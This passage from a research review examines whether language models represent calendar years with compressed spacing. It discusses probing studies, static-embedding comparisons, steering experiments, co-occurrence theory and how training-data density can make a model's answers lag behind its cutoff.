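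AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) found in *Number Representations in LLMs* that the measured spacing between numbers depends on the method used. They reduced the activations for each number to a single value and calculated an index that equals 1 for logarithmic spacing and 10 for even spacing. When they used the direction in which the activations varied most, the index ranged from 0.54 to 1.33 across six models. When they used the direction that best tracked the numbers themselves, it ranged from 1.15 to almost 15. A model's activations have thousands of dimensions, so numbers can be compressed along one direction and more evenly spaced along another, and the same may be true of years.

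*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) found that a linear probe recovered the logarithm of a number from Mistral 7B's activations with an R² above 0.998 on a controlled dataset, but only 0.51 on numbers taken from scientific papers. Numbers have many uses in such papers, and the model may represent them differently for each use.

Findings about numbers and durations may not apply to dates. A duration has a natural zero, so a ten-minute wait is twice as long as a five-minute one. Calendar years have no natural zero, so the ratio of the year 2000 to the year 1000 is meaningless, and logarithmic compression of dates makes sense only relative to a chosen reference point. Evidence that models compress durations doesn't show whether they have such a point for calendar years.

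A logarithmic pattern in the activations may also have little effect on what a model does. Cacioli's two main models arranged durations logarithmically but performed at chance when asked which of two durations was longer. They may have had trouble converting units, since the questions mixed seconds, hours and days. In an experiment with numbers, Cacioli altered Llama's activations along the direction that tracked numerical size. This affected the model's comparisons about four times as much as altering them in a random direction in an early layer, but only 1.2 times as much in a later layer, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest.

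The resemblance to human perception also has limits. In people and animals, the internal signal for a quantity becomes noisier in proportion to the quantity's size. In *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, Cacioli (2026) tested three models for a similar pattern by placing each number in five different sentences and measuring how much the models' activations varied. In all three, the activations varied slightly less for larger numbers than for smaller ones. Variation across sentences is only a stand-in for noise, but the result is a reason to be cautious about claims that models perceive quantities, or time, as people do.

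### A similarity rating is not a date

Even if the compression in the ratings is real, it doesn't show that a model dates old events wrongly. The prompt asks how similar two years are, and a reasonable person might answer that 1600 and 1700 have more in common than 1900 and 2000, because technology and everyday life changed so much in the twentieth century, while still knowing that both pairs are a hundred years apart. A language model could likewise rate 1600 and 1700 as very similar, yet subtract one from the other correctly and place the Gunpowder Plot in 1605.

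Similarity ratings also involve only bare years, not people or events. Testing whether a model compresses history itself requires comparing the known dates of items such as historical figures and published works with the dates a probe recovers from the model's activations.

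## Do internal activations keep the spacing of years or only their order?

Activations preserve the order of historical periods well, and the dates that probes recover from them appear fairly evenly spaced across the centuries. The tests use the names of people and works rather than bare years, and they are too coarse to rule out some compression of ancient dates. The results are easy to misread because a probe can make old dates too recent even if the activations don't, and large errors can hide a real timeline.

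### Reading dates from names

The standard experiment comes from Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They collected three sets of dated names, ran them through the Llama 2 base models, and trained a linear probe to predict each date from the activations at the name's last token. The table gives R² on names the probe was not trained on.

| Set | Items | Period | 7B | 13B | 70B |
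|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 1000 BC to AD 2000 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 1950 to 2020 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| *New York Times* headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 2010 to 2020 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

They fitted the probes by *ridge regression*, which chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ (true date − predicted date)² + λ Σ w²

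The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. Without this penalty, a probe with thousands of weights could fit chance patterns in the training names.

Small neural networks, which can fit curves, did hardly better than these linear probes. Adding a question about the date to the prompt also made little difference, so the name alone was enough to produce the information. Accuracy rose through the first half of each model's layers and then levelled off.

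Gurnee and Tegmark kept at most the 350 most famous people who died in each decade, so their historical figures don't follow the steep rise in text density towards the present. The decades since the late fourteenth century are close to that limit, while earlier ones have far fewer people. Only about a fifth of the figures died before 1150.

A probe could succeed even if the model had nothing like a timeline. For example, the model might have a separate feature for each century, with no order among them, and the probe could learn a date for each feature and add them up. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left a whole century of figures out of the probe's training and tested whether the probe could date them. They did the same with decades of works and years of headlines.

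These tests were scored by *proximity error*, which for each item is the share of other items whose predicted dates fall closer to its correct date than its own prediction does. Guessing gives 0.5. For the 70B model, leaving out the century raised the error for historical figures only from 0.115 to 0.119. The error for works rose from 0.105 to 0.122, and for headlines from 0.182 to 0.200. If the model had only unordered century features, the probe would have had no basis for dating items from the omitted century, so the result is evidence against such features. It is weaker evidence about spacing, because few predictions fall in antiquity and the probe can therefore misdate an ancient figure by centuries with little effect on the proximity error.

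Gurnee and Tegmark also trained probes on just a few *principal components*, the directions in which the activations vary most, and then added more. Spearman rank correlation rose much faster than R². They take this to mean that the model arranges events in its own coordinate system, and that the probe needs extra parameters to convert those coordinates into calendar dates. Similarly, when they left a country out of the training data for a geographical probe, the probe tended to place it in the right direction relative to other countries but at the wrong coordinates.

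However, part of the gap between rank correlation and R² comes from how they are defined. For a least-squares fit, R² is the square of the ordinary correlation between predicted and true dates, so a correlation of 0.7 gives an R² of 0.49. Rank correlation is usually close to ordinary correlation, so it would exceed R² even if the model spaced its dates perfectly evenly.

### How a probe can compress time

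A least-squares probe tends to date old figures too late and recent figures too early, whatever scale the model uses. When a name gives only a weak clue to its date, the guess with the smallest expected squared error lies closer to the average. The size of this shrinkage follows from a property of least squares, which leaves the errors uncorrelated with the predictions. If y is the true date and ŷ the predicted one, the slope of predicted dates against true dates is

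Cov(ŷ, y) / Var(y) = Var(ŷ) / Var(y) = R²

At an R² of 0.835, the probe dates a figure who died 1,000 years before the mean death year to 835 years before it on average, which is 165 years too late. If the mean is 1400, the probe dates a death in AD 400 to about 565 and a death in 1900 to about 1818. It shrinks the 1,500 years between them to about 1,250, even though this calculation doesn't assume that the model compresses time.

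The formula is exact only for ordinary least squares on the names used to fit the probe. The ridge penalty pushes the slope on those names below R². For new names, including those used to compute the 0.835 figure, the formula is an approximation.

This shrinkage shortens every century by the same amount, about 16 years in the example, whereas temporal compression shortens distant centuries more than recent ones. Uneven knowledge could make the two hard to tell apart. If a model has learned almost nothing about minor Byzantine officials, their names may produce activations typical of an unknown person, and the probe will place them near the middle of the range. Predictions for poorly documented centuries would then bunch together even if the model spaced years evenly.

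Two plots of the residuals (predicted date minus true date) would help to separate the probe's shrinkage from a real distortion. Shrinkage alone makes the residuals fall in a straight line when they are plotted against the true date, from too late for the distant past to too early for recent times. This trend disappears when they are plotted against the predicted date, because the errors are uncorrelated with the predictions. A curve in the second plot would suggest that the model's scale is uneven, since no straight-line conversion fits it.

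Neither outcome would be conclusive. A skewed distribution of death years can also bend the second plot. The plot could also be flat even if the scale is uneven, because a probe with thousands of weights may combine several directions in a way that straightens the scale.

### How far word associations go

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) questions whether results like these show that models have an internal timeline at all. Texts about people from the same period mention the same wars, offices and institutions. A model could give contemporaries similar activations for that reason alone, and a probe would then recover their dates.

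One way to test this is with *static embeddings*. A static embedding is a fixed list of numbers for a word, computed from the words it occurs with. For each historical figure in the 2023 study, Barenholtz averaged the embeddings of the words in the name, then fitted the same kind of probe. R² for the year of death was 0.42 with Word2Vec, 0.50 with GloVe and 0.57 with fastText, three widely used sets of embeddings. Llama 2 7B reached 0.78 in the same tests.

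Much of the remaining gap comes from identifying which person a name refers to. Averaged word embeddings can't distinguish two people called John Smith, so Barenholtz also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article. On the 63% of figures with such a vector, R² was 0.80, compared with 0.82 for Llama 2 7B, a difference too small to be reliable. The comparison favours the static vectors because they are already matched to the right person and come from Wikipedia, as does much of the information in the dataset. Still, it shows that fixed associations can carry nearly all the date information that the probe finds in this model.

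Barenholtz concludes that the transformer's advantage over averaged word embeddings lies mostly in placing people in the right century. This is true, but it follows almost automatically from the range of the data. The test figures died over a span of nearly 2,800 years, and differences between centuries account for 99.6% of the variance in their death years. Almost any improvement in R² would therefore count as better sorting into centuries. A label with only three values (before 500, 500 to 1400, after 1400) would give an R² of 0.80. Llama 2 7B's median error is 95 years, so "the right century" also overstates its accuracy. The median error is 133 years for Pythia 2.8B, an open model from 2023, and 175 years for GloVe.

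One of Barenholtz's results is indirect evidence about spacing. Replacing each Llama 2 7B prediction with the average prediction for everyone from that person's true century raised R² from 0.78 to 0.94. Averaging removes most of the random error and leaves the systematic error, which places whole centuries too early or too late. Uniform shrinkage with a slope of 0.78 would by itself produce an R² of about 0.95, because it leaves (1 − 0.78)², or about 5%, of the variance unexplained.

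Only about 1% of the variance is then left for uneven spacing. This estimate is rough because the slope on new names may not be exactly 0.78. Even 1% is enough to allow a further error of about 100 years, on average, among the fifth of figures who died before 1150. So severe compression seems unlikely in the dates that the probe recovers, but mild compression of antiquity remains possible.

Barenholtz also divided the historical figures by date into five groups of roughly equal size and left out each in turn, a harder test than leaving out one century. For the three middle groups, which cover 1151 to 1814, Llama 2 7B had median errors of 133, 108 and 97 years, compared with 101 years when the omitted names came from all periods. GloVe also did about as well on these three groups as on a random selection, so the ability to date people from an omitted period doesn't distinguish a language model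 from word associations.

Predictions were far off at both ends of the range. The median error for Llama 2 7B was 509 years for people who died before 1151 and 337 years for those who died after 1814. Its R² pooled over all five groups was only 0.19, though the static embeddings did worse, at between −0.27 and −0.11. A probe trained without ancient figures has to extrapolate to them, and its narrower range of training dates also pulls its predictions more strongly towards the mean. These errors are therefore poor evidence that the model's own scale becomes unreliable in antiquity.

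### Order within a century

A real timeline should also put people from the same century in the right order. Barenholtz tested this by subtracting each century's mean from the true and predicted dates and correlating what remained. A perfect timeline would give a correlation of 1, and knowing only the century would give 0. No representation scored above 0.14.

The last column of the table shows a rough estimate of the correlation that an evenly spaced timeline would produce if it had the same R² as each representation. Death years within a century have a standard deviation of about 29 years if they are evenly spread. Over the whole test set, the standard deviation is about 450 years, as Barenholtz's figures imply. If a probe's predictions consist of uniformly shrunken dates plus random error, the expected correlation within a century is approximately

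r ≈ (29 / 450) × √(R² / (1 − R²))

| Representation | Figures tested | R² | Correlation within centuries | Expected from an even timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 7,316 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Word2Vec | 7,316 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Pythia 2.8B, last token before any processing | 7,316 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Pythia 2.8B, all tokens before any processing | 7,316 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
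| Pythia 2.8B, selected layer | 7,316 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Pythia 2.8B, selected layer, 300 components | 7,316 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Llama 2 7B, last token before any processing | 7,316 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 7B, all tokens before any processing | 7,316 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Llama 2 7B, selected layer | 7,316 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Llama 2 7B, selected layer, 300 components | 7,316 | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
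| fastText | 4,707 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, words of the name | 4,707 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, vector for the person | 4,707 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

The last three rows cover only people with a Wikipedia2Vec vector. Their death years have a standard deviation of 482 years, so the estimates for those rows use that value.

The observed and expected correlations never differ by more than about 0.02. A smooth timeline with errors of this size would therefore produce the low correlations within centuries, so they don't show that a model merely sorts people into centuries. They don't rule this out either, because static embeddings fit the same pattern.

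*Concept Incongruence* (Bai, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a study of how models behave when they play historical characters, has a similar problem. It includes probes trained on the songs, films and books from the 2023 study. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation between predicted and true release dates was 0.87 across 1950 to 2020 as a whole, but ranged from −0.11 to 0.31 within five-year bins. The paper concludes that the model represents time in relative rather than absolute terms.

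But the probe's typical error was 7.3 years, longer than a whole bin. The works' release dates have a standard deviation of about 17 years, so the formula above predicts a correlation of roughly 0.17 within a five-year bin. The actual average, weighted by the number of works in each bin, is 0.21. With errors this large, the probe can't reliably sort events a year or two apart, even if the activations preserve the spacing of years.

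Bai and colleagues also report that the model's dates shift when it plays a character. They trained probes on questions about US presidents, with and without role-play. For Llama, the rank correlation fell only slightly with role-play, from 0.996 to 0.974, but the typical error grew from 2.6 to 10.8 years. They suggest that role-play shifts all the dates by an offset while preserving their order. However, they trained a new probe for the role-play condition, and its constant term would have absorbed any offset common to all characters. Offsets that vary between characters, or more noise, would fit the result better.

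A model can evidently also produce an exact year for someone even if a linear probe on the name recovers only a rough date. When Bai and colleagues asked Llama directly when each of 100 well-known people had died, it named the correct year about 91% of the time without role-play. The comparison is loose, because the people in that list, such as Albert Einstein and Marilyn Monroe, are much more famous than most of the 37,539 figures.

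The probes are far more precise for recent works than for historical figures. With the standard deviations above, the R² values for Llama 2 70B correspond to typical errors of around 180 years for figures and 6 years for works. This resembles temporal compression, which predicts that models distinguish recent years more finely. But Gurnee and Tegmark fitted separate probes to the two sets and chose works with many Wikipedia page views, so the difference may only reflect how much the model knows about each kind of item.

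### Moving a date inside the model

In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) tested whether models use this information by altering the activations. They first looked for directions in the activations of Llama 2 13B that predicted the birth year the model would give for each person. Seven directions together predicted these years with an R² of 0.91. The researchers then pushed the activations along one direction at a time and asked the model for the birth year again.

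Heinzerling and Inui's example is the philosopher Karl Popper, born in 1902. Increasingly strong edits along one direction changed the model's answer for his birth year to 1929, 1957, 1964, 1968 and finally 2012. The rank correlation between edit strength and the answer was 0.98, but equal increases in strength moved the answer by 0 to 44 years. This still meets their definition of a monotonic representation, which requires larger values to lie further along a direction but sets no condition on the distances between them. The steps for one person are also a poor guide to how the model spaces years internally, because it outputs only its most likely answer, which can stay the same as the edit gets stronger and then jump.

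Other interventions affect coarser distinctions. Gurnee and Tegmark found a single neuron in Llama 2 7B whose value tracked the release dates of works. Fixing it at different values changed the decade the model predicted after "was written in 19" for a song, a film and a book. Van Adrichem and colleagues changed verb tenses in OLMo 2 7B by swapping activations along only one direction. In the early layers, the swap worked even when the replacement came from a four-digit number that wasn't a date. Tense mainly separates the past from the present and future, so this experiment doesn't show how the model represents the distance between two past years.

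An, Liu and colleagues (2026) steered models between whole eras in *Time Travel Engine*. For English, they used Old (450 to 1150), Middle (1150 to 1500), Early Modern (1500 to 1700) and Modern. In their basic method, they had a model answer the same questions in the persona of each era and subtracted the average activations of the Modern answers from those of the older ones. They then added the difference to the model's activations while it answered a new prompt. One version of the method also used activations from real historical texts.

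With the Early Modern signal, Qwen2.5 14B used the spelling and grammar of Shakespeare's time to answer a question about how to live well. The signals also improved the model's predictions of real historical texts, most of all when the signal matched the text's period. So the signals causally affect the model's output, but much of the effect is on language rather than dates. For example, the Old English signal could make the model answer a Chinese prompt in Old English.

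An and colleagues tested knowledge separately by counting how many of the people, inventions and other things in the answers belonged to a later era than the target. Their preferred method draws a smooth curve through the four eras. With it, an average of 26% of these items were too modern in the Qwen base model's answers, but results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. In the other three models, all post-trained, a simpler method that treats the eras as separate points did better. When An and colleagues removed the component associated with writing style, the Old signal allowed more modern content into the answers, so style and period were hard to separate in this case.

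They conclude that models represent time as a continuous curve. Their maps of the activations show the eras in chronological order, but the steering path is smooth because it follows the curve they fitted, and the scores are averages over the eras that anchor that curve. They also acknowledge that the method favours the overall shape over local detail. Because the eras differ greatly in length, equal steps between them wouldn't correspond to equal numbers of years. The experiments are good evidence that models distinguish broad periods and put them in order, but they can't establish how far apart a model places 1600 and 1700.

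### Is there an internal timeline?

Gurnee and Tegmark conclude that language models learn linear representations of time and have some of the basic ingredients of a world model. They also conjecture that a model has reference points at several levels of detail and represents each event as a mixture of the nearest ones. Larger models would have more reference points and could therefore place events more accurately. The reference points could easily be closer together for well-documented periods, which would make distances in the activations a poor measure of distances in years.

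Barenholtz argues that accurate probes and success on new names can't establish that a model has a timeline, since static embeddings achieve much the same, not that models lack one. The largest model in that comparison was Llama 2 7B, so the conclusion may not hold for larger or more recent models. The comparison also doesn't cover interventions. The neuron and birth-year experiments show that models use some of this temporal information when they produce dates, which supports Gurnee and Tegmark on that point.

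Barenholtz recommends testing items whose dates conflict with the words around them, to distinguish a timeline from word associations. Theodor Mommsen would be a good candidate. He was a historian of Rome who died in 1903, but texts about him are full of consuls, legions and Roman law.

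## Can uneven text density explain the compression?

Uneven text density could produce the compression that the similarity ratings suggest, but existing experiments can't separate it from other causes. The compression may also come from the way writers mention years together, the digits of the years, or writers' habit of treating the distant past in broad periods. Several of these causes may operate at once. Their predictions differ most clearly for a model whose training text covers every year equally.

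### Finer resolution where there is more text

Suppose that a model's ability to tell neighbouring years apart is proportional to the amount of text about them, and that this amount is inversely proportional to a year's age x, counted back from a reference year. Resolution at age x is then k/x, where k is a constant. Adding up the resolution over all the years between ages a and b gives the distance between them:

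d(a, b) = ∫ₐᵇ (k/x) dx = k ln(b/a)

Li and colleagues used the same formula, apart from the constant, for two past years. With 2025 as the reference year, the distance between 1900 and 2000 is 14 times the distance between 1100 and 1200.

If text density instead halves every h years, the distance between events a and b years ago is proportional to 2^(−a/h) − 2^(−b/h). With a half-life of 125 years, the distance between 1900 and 2000 is 84 times the distance between 1100 and 1200. Logarithmic distance grows without limit as events get older, whereas with this exponential decay everything before 1525 takes up only a sixteenth of the model's whole timeline of the past.

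Density proportional to 1/age and exponential decay with a half-life of 125 years are both consistent with the Wikipedia counts by Samoilenko and colleagues, in which 60% to 80% of mentions are of years since 1800. With ages counted back from 2017, the 1/age curve puts 79% of mentions in that period, or 72% if density stays level over the last ten years. The exponential puts 70% there. Exact counts for the years before 1500 would distinguish the curves better, since the 1/age versions put 9% to 12% of mentions there and the exponential about 5%.

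The idea that resolution follows frequency has a precedent in research on the senses. Ganguli and Simoncelli (2016), in *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding*, worked out the best way to allocate a population of noisy neurons when each responds to a limited range of values. The best allocation depends on how often each value occurs in the environment, so those frequencies predict both how the neurons are allocated and how well an observer can tell similar values apart.

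However, the theory doesn't require resolution to be proportional to frequency. In *Implicit embedding of prior probabilities in optimally efficient neural populations*, Ganguli and Simoncelli (2012) considered several goals that a neural population might serve, including conveying information and telling stimuli apart. For each goal, the optimal resolution was a power of frequency, but the exponent can differ between goals. The table shows how much the exponent matters for years. It again uses a half-life of 125 years, and the square root is only an illustration.

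| Text density | Resolution proportional to | Distance 1900–2000 divided by distance 1100–1200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/age | Square root of density | 3.7 |
| 1/age | Density | 14 |
| 1/age² | Square root of density | 14 |
| 1/age² | Density | 244 |
| Exponential | Square root of density | 9 |
| Exponential | Density | 84 |

Two different sets of assumptions give exactly the same logarithmic spacing, with a ratio of 14. So even a perfect logarithmic pattern in a model's judgements would not show that text density falls as 1/age, or that resolution is proportional to density. Researchers would need to measure density separately.

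It is also uncertain whether the theory applies to language models. It describes neurons whose responses vary randomly, whereas a model computes the same activations every time it reads "1612" in the same context, and "1612" and "1613" are already different inputs. The analogy is closer in that a model has a limited number of parameters, and training adds up prediction errors over the whole corpus, so years with more text have more influence on the result. But training isn't guaranteed to find the best possible arrangement.

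The biggest gap in the argument is the step from resolution to distance, which Fechner also had to assume. A model with low resolution in the distant past has trouble telling 1612 from 1613, but it doesn't necessarily compress the period by placing 1600 close to 1700, because its estimates could be imprecise and still centre on the right years. The probes on historical figures are compatible with this, since they recovered fairly evenly spaced dates with large errors.

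The resolution argument does fit the high similarity ratings for future years, which have hardly any text about them.

### Years that writers mention together

Karkada and colleagues explain the arrangement of years in a way that cancels out their frequency. They start with static embeddings trained on English Wikipedia. For every pair of words, they count how often the two occur within 16 words of each other, giving more weight to closer pairs. If P_ij is the resulting share for words i and j, and P_i and P_j are the overall shares of the two words, the normalised co-occurrence is

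M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½ (P_ij + P_i P_j)]

M is zero when two words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, and positive when they do so more often. Suppose 1710 and 1720 are each one-twentieth as common as 2000 and 2010. By chance, the older pair would occur together 1/400 as often as the recent pair. But if each pair occurs together three times as often as chance predicts, M equals 1 for both.

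The embedding then gives each word a vector, chosen so that the dot product of any two vectors approximates their value of M. For years, Karkada and colleagues assume that M depends only on the interval between them, a property they call *translation symmetry*. In their Wikipedia data, M falls roughly exponentially as the interval Δ grows:

C(Δ) = e^(−Δ/σ)

The parameter σ, measured in years, determines how quickly the association fades. Some of the real values of M are negative, so the researchers shifted the curve by a constant before fitting it, but a constant makes no difference to the distance between two years. That distance follows from the rule for subtracting vectors:

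|w_i − w_j|² = w_i·w_i + w_j·w_j − 2 w_i·w_j = 2C(0) − 2C(Δ) = 2(1 − e^(−Δ/σ))

The distance between two years depends only on the interval between them, so 1700 and 1710 are exactly as far apart as 2000 and 2010. Distances level off as intervals get longer. If σ is 50 years, two years a century apart are only 2.2 times as far apart as two years a decade apart. This leveling off is the same in every period, so it isn't temporal compression. In this ideal case, unequal frequency alone leaves the years evenly spaced. This is an inference from the theory, which Karkada and colleagues developed to explain the shape of the curve rather than to test for compression.

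### The curve of years

The vectors for the years form a smooth curve. According to the theory, each of its principal components is a wave over time. The longest wave separates early years from late ones, the next bends the line into an open loop, and shorter, weaker waves add ripples. A linear probe can combine these waves into a nearly straight timeline, and each extra wave makes the dates more precise. This may partly explain why Gurnee and Tegmark's probes needed only a few components to get the order of events roughly right but many more to predict their dates.

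A two-dimensional map of such a curve can look compressed even when the full curve is evenly spaced. For example, suppose the map shows only the first two components for the years 1700 to 2020, with an illustrative σ of 80 years. By Karkada and colleagues' formulas, neighbouring years around 1716 are then only 37% as far apart as those around 1780. Years around 2004 are also squeezed compared with those around 1940. The squeezing comes from leaving out the other components, and its position depends on σ and the range of years.

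This weakens one piece of evidence for compression. On Li and colleagues' maps of embedding models, the distant past and distant future both bunch together, and these are also the two ends of the tested range. An evenly spaced curve might produce some of the same bunching, although the calculation doesn't carry over exactly because Li and colleagues used a different method to flatten the distances.

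Karkada and colleagues compared their predictions with the Wikipedia embeddings and with the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model Google released in 2024. For the years 1700 to 2020, both formed the predicted kind of curve. The Wikipedia curve has small kinks at the First and Second World Wars because the many articles about them slightly break the symmetry.

The theory also assumes that the matrix of M values has no negative eigenvalues, which is false for real text. As a result, it usually gets the absolute size of the components wrong, though it predicts their relative sizes and wavelengths well. Karkada and colleagues show that a weaker assumption can replace this one. The distance between two years then still depends only on the interval between them, so the inference about even spacing holds.

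They tested no years before 1700, which is a more serious limitation for the question of compression. Li and colleagues' range begins in 1525, and the historical figures in the probe studies go back to 1000 BC. Translation symmetry could hold well over the last three centuries but fail for earlier years.

### What would make the spacing uneven

In this theory, compression could arise if associations between years faded more slowly in the distant past. Writers might mention 1300 alongside 1350 as readily as 2000 alongside 2005. If M depended on the ratio of two years' ages rather than on the interval between them, the years would be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The local value of σ would then grow in proportion to age.

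This seems unlikely over the period that Karkada and colleagues studied. If ages are counted back from 2025, σ would have to be 13 times as large around 1700 as around 2000. Such a large change is hard to reconcile with their finding that translation symmetry describes the data accurately. A smaller increase, or one confined to earlier centuries, remains possible.

Sampling noise could also distort the spacing, because rare years have few co-occurrences to count. But random errors in M would scatter the vectors for rare years, and might even push them apart. Compression would need an additional cause, such as a training method that adjusts the vectors of rare words so little that they stay close to a common starting point.

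A shortage of dimensions could have a similar effect, because a model with limited capacity can't preserve every pattern in its training data. If training favours the most frequent patterns, the model may keep the differences between recent years and lose those between medieval ones. Text density would then matter after all, for much the same reason as in the resolution argument.

Karkada and colleagues' method avoids this bias by giving every pair of words equal weight, but a language model's training objective has it because it counts every token in the corpus. Their theory therefore shows that uneven frequency doesn't have to compress time, but it could still do so in a language model.

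### Digits and tokens

Years are written as numbers, so a model's judgements of them could partly reflect how it handles numbers in general. Numerical size can't explain why the distant past would be compressed, because it would slightly compress recent years instead. How a model tokenizes years has a different effect. Gemma 2 2B treats each digit as a separate token, and Karkada and colleagues found that it produces similar activations for years that share their last digit or last two digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935.

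Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the direction controlling verb tense in OLMo 2 7B also responds to ordinary numbers. When they replaced the value along this direction with the value from a number in a sum, such as 999 − 1 + 1789, the model's choice of tense changed to match that number in 100% of cases at layer 4, 62% at layer 18 and 35% at layer 22. The rate for a random direction was 14%. The model thus seems to represent years much like other four-digit numbers in early layers and to distinguish them more in later ones.

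Shared digits alone should affect every century equally, because 1612 and 1613 have as many digits in common as 2012 and 2013. But they could add to compression if a model relies on them more when it has little other information about a year. Similar spelling may be a large part of the information it has about 1612 and 1613, unlike 2012 and 2013.

If this explanation is right, edit distance should predict a model's ratings better for pairs of old years than for pairs of recent ones. Li and colleagues could check this with the ratings they already have. Their control condition with plain numbers shows, however, that digits don't fully explain the ratings.

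### Broad periods in the text itself

Writers may also describe the distant past less precisely than the present. A historian can often date an event of 1998 to the day but may only be able to place a medieval one within a reign or a century. Similarly, "medieval" covers about a thousand years, while "dot-com bubble" covers only a few. A model that learned these habits might treat 1200 and 1300 as similar no matter how much text about each it was trained on.

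This idea fits into the co-occurrence theory. In one version of the theory, Karkada and colleagues suppose that each word is most common around a particular time and less common further from it, so the association between two words depends on how much their periods overlap. They developed this version for the seasons, where "ski" goes with winter and "beach" with summer. Applied to history, it implies that words with broad periods would make associations between years fade more slowly, which corresponds to the larger σ that compression requires.

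Researchers could therefore look for this cause in the text alone by estimating σ for each century, including those before 1700. If σ increased steadily with age, the compression would exist before any model is trained. Embedding models provide less direct evidence because low text density and shared digits would affect them too.

### An experiment with equal amounts of text

The most direct test of text density would be to train two language models from scratch, one on text with the usual bias towards recent years and one on text that covers every year equally. Both corpora would need the same total size, so that the comparison didn't simply reward the model with more data. The researchers would then compare how each model judges pairs of past years, leaving out future years and avoiding the dividing line that dominated Li and colleagues' results. The possible causes of compression lead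 to different predictions:

| Cause of compression | Expected result with equal text for every year |
|---|---|
| Resolution proportional to text density | Even spacing |
| Limited dimensions that favour frequent years | Mostly even spacing |
| Greater reliance on digits for thinly covered years | Less compression, but similar digits still matter |
| Broad periods in writing about the distant past | Compression remains |

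Some earlier experiments used parts of this design. Dhingra and colleagues used news articles spread evenly over time, but the articles covered only nine years, and the tests measured factual knowledge rather than distance in time. Gurnee and Tegmark capped the number of historical figures per decade, which evened out the data for the probe but not the text that Llama 2 had learned from.

Van Adrichem and colleagues came closest to changing the distribution of years. They fine-tuned one version of OLMo 2 1B on examples without years, and eight others on examples with every year shifted by a constant, such as 200. But they did this after pretraining, and they measured which year the models treated as the present, not how far apart the models placed past years. Shifting every year equally also moves the peak in text density without flattening it.

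The equal corpus would be difficult to build because it would have to balance the years that documents are about, and many documents never state those years in digits. An experiment with months suggests that balancing only the explicit mentions would probably not be enough. Karkada and colleagues removed from their Wikipedia counts all the information about which months occur together, but the months still formed a circle in embeddings with 1,000 dimensions because seasonal words preserved their order. Names such as Napoleon and Churchill could preserve the order of years in the same way.

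The years with the least text would also limit the size of the corpus. There is so little text about earlier centuries that most of the text about recent years would have to be removed. Starting in 1800 would help because records are fuller from then on, but it would also weaken the test. Small models like those Thomas and colleagues trained on single years of web text might be enough.

A third corpus could move the peak instead of removing it, for example by including more text about the 1850s than about any other decade. If resolution follows text density, the model should distinguish years most finely in the 1850s, so its reference year would move there too. If the reference year stayed near the end of the training data, something other than density would have to explain it.

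Existing results provide very weak evidence that reference years follow text density. Three of the five reference years that Li and colleagues estimated fall between 2010 and 2012. These are closer to the peaks that van Adrichem and colleagues found in OLMo 2's pretraining data, at 2008 and 2010, than to the end of those data in 2023.

This is only a conjecture, because it compares models with different training data. The other two estimates, 2020 and 2024, don't fit it. Two of the five estimates come from models in the same family, 2012 for Qwen2.5 14B and 2020 for Qwen2.5 72B. If those models learned from mostly the same text, its densest year can't explain both estimates.

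## Do a model's answers favour recent years or lag behind them?

A model's answers favour recent years over earlier decades, but the year they favour most is often some years before its training data end. Llama 2 showed both effects when it answered the undated questions from Zhao and colleagues. Its answers matched 2019 best, ahead of both 2010 and 2022, the last year in its training data.

### An office with three holders

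For example, suppose Adams held an office from 2010 to 2014, Baker from 2015 to 2021, and Clark from the start of 2022, and a model's training data end in December 2023. Text about the office has become more plentiful, so the data include 100 undated statements naming Adams as the holder for each year of his term, 200 naming Baker for each year of his, and 300 naming Clark for each year of his.

| Holder | Years in office by the cutoff | Statements per year | Total | Share |
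|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 5 | 100 | 500 | 20% |
| Baker | 7 | 200 | 1,400 | 56% |
| Clark | 2 | 300 | 600 | 24% |

Training pushes the model's probabilities towards these shares, because that minimises its prediction error on the statements. When asked who holds the office, the model is therefore most likely to name Baker, who left two years before the data end. Clark gets more text per year than either predecessor, but would need four years and eight months in office to match Baker's total, even if no new text about Baker appeared.

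The problem gets worse because much of the text about the most recent period has not been written by the cutoff. If only half of the text about 2023 exists by then, Clark's total drops to 450, or 19%, slightly below Adams's share.

The model in this example has still learned that Clark held the office. If it gave statements about Clark 2.4 times as much weight, Clark would narrowly overtake Baker. Naming 2023 in the question could add that weight, provided enough of the statements about Clark appear near that date.

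One of Llama 2 7B's answers lagged behind the model's own training data, which ended in September 2022. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, asked the model who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, and it named Thomas Tuchel instead of Luis Enrique. Luis Enrique arrived in 2023, after the data ended, but Tuchel had left in December 2020, and the club had appointed two more coaches before September 2022. When asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, the model named Tom Wolf instead of Josh Shapiro. That answer was also out of date, but it did not lag behind the training data, because Wolf was still governor when the data ended.

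### Llama 2 and the year 2019

Zhao and colleagues built their test from tables in the English Wikipedia that list facts by year. They used GPT-4 to turn the tables into questions, and judged 185 of a sample of 200 to be correct. They scored each reply from 0 to 100 by its word overlap with the right answer for each year from 2000 to 2023, and also recorded the highest of these scores.

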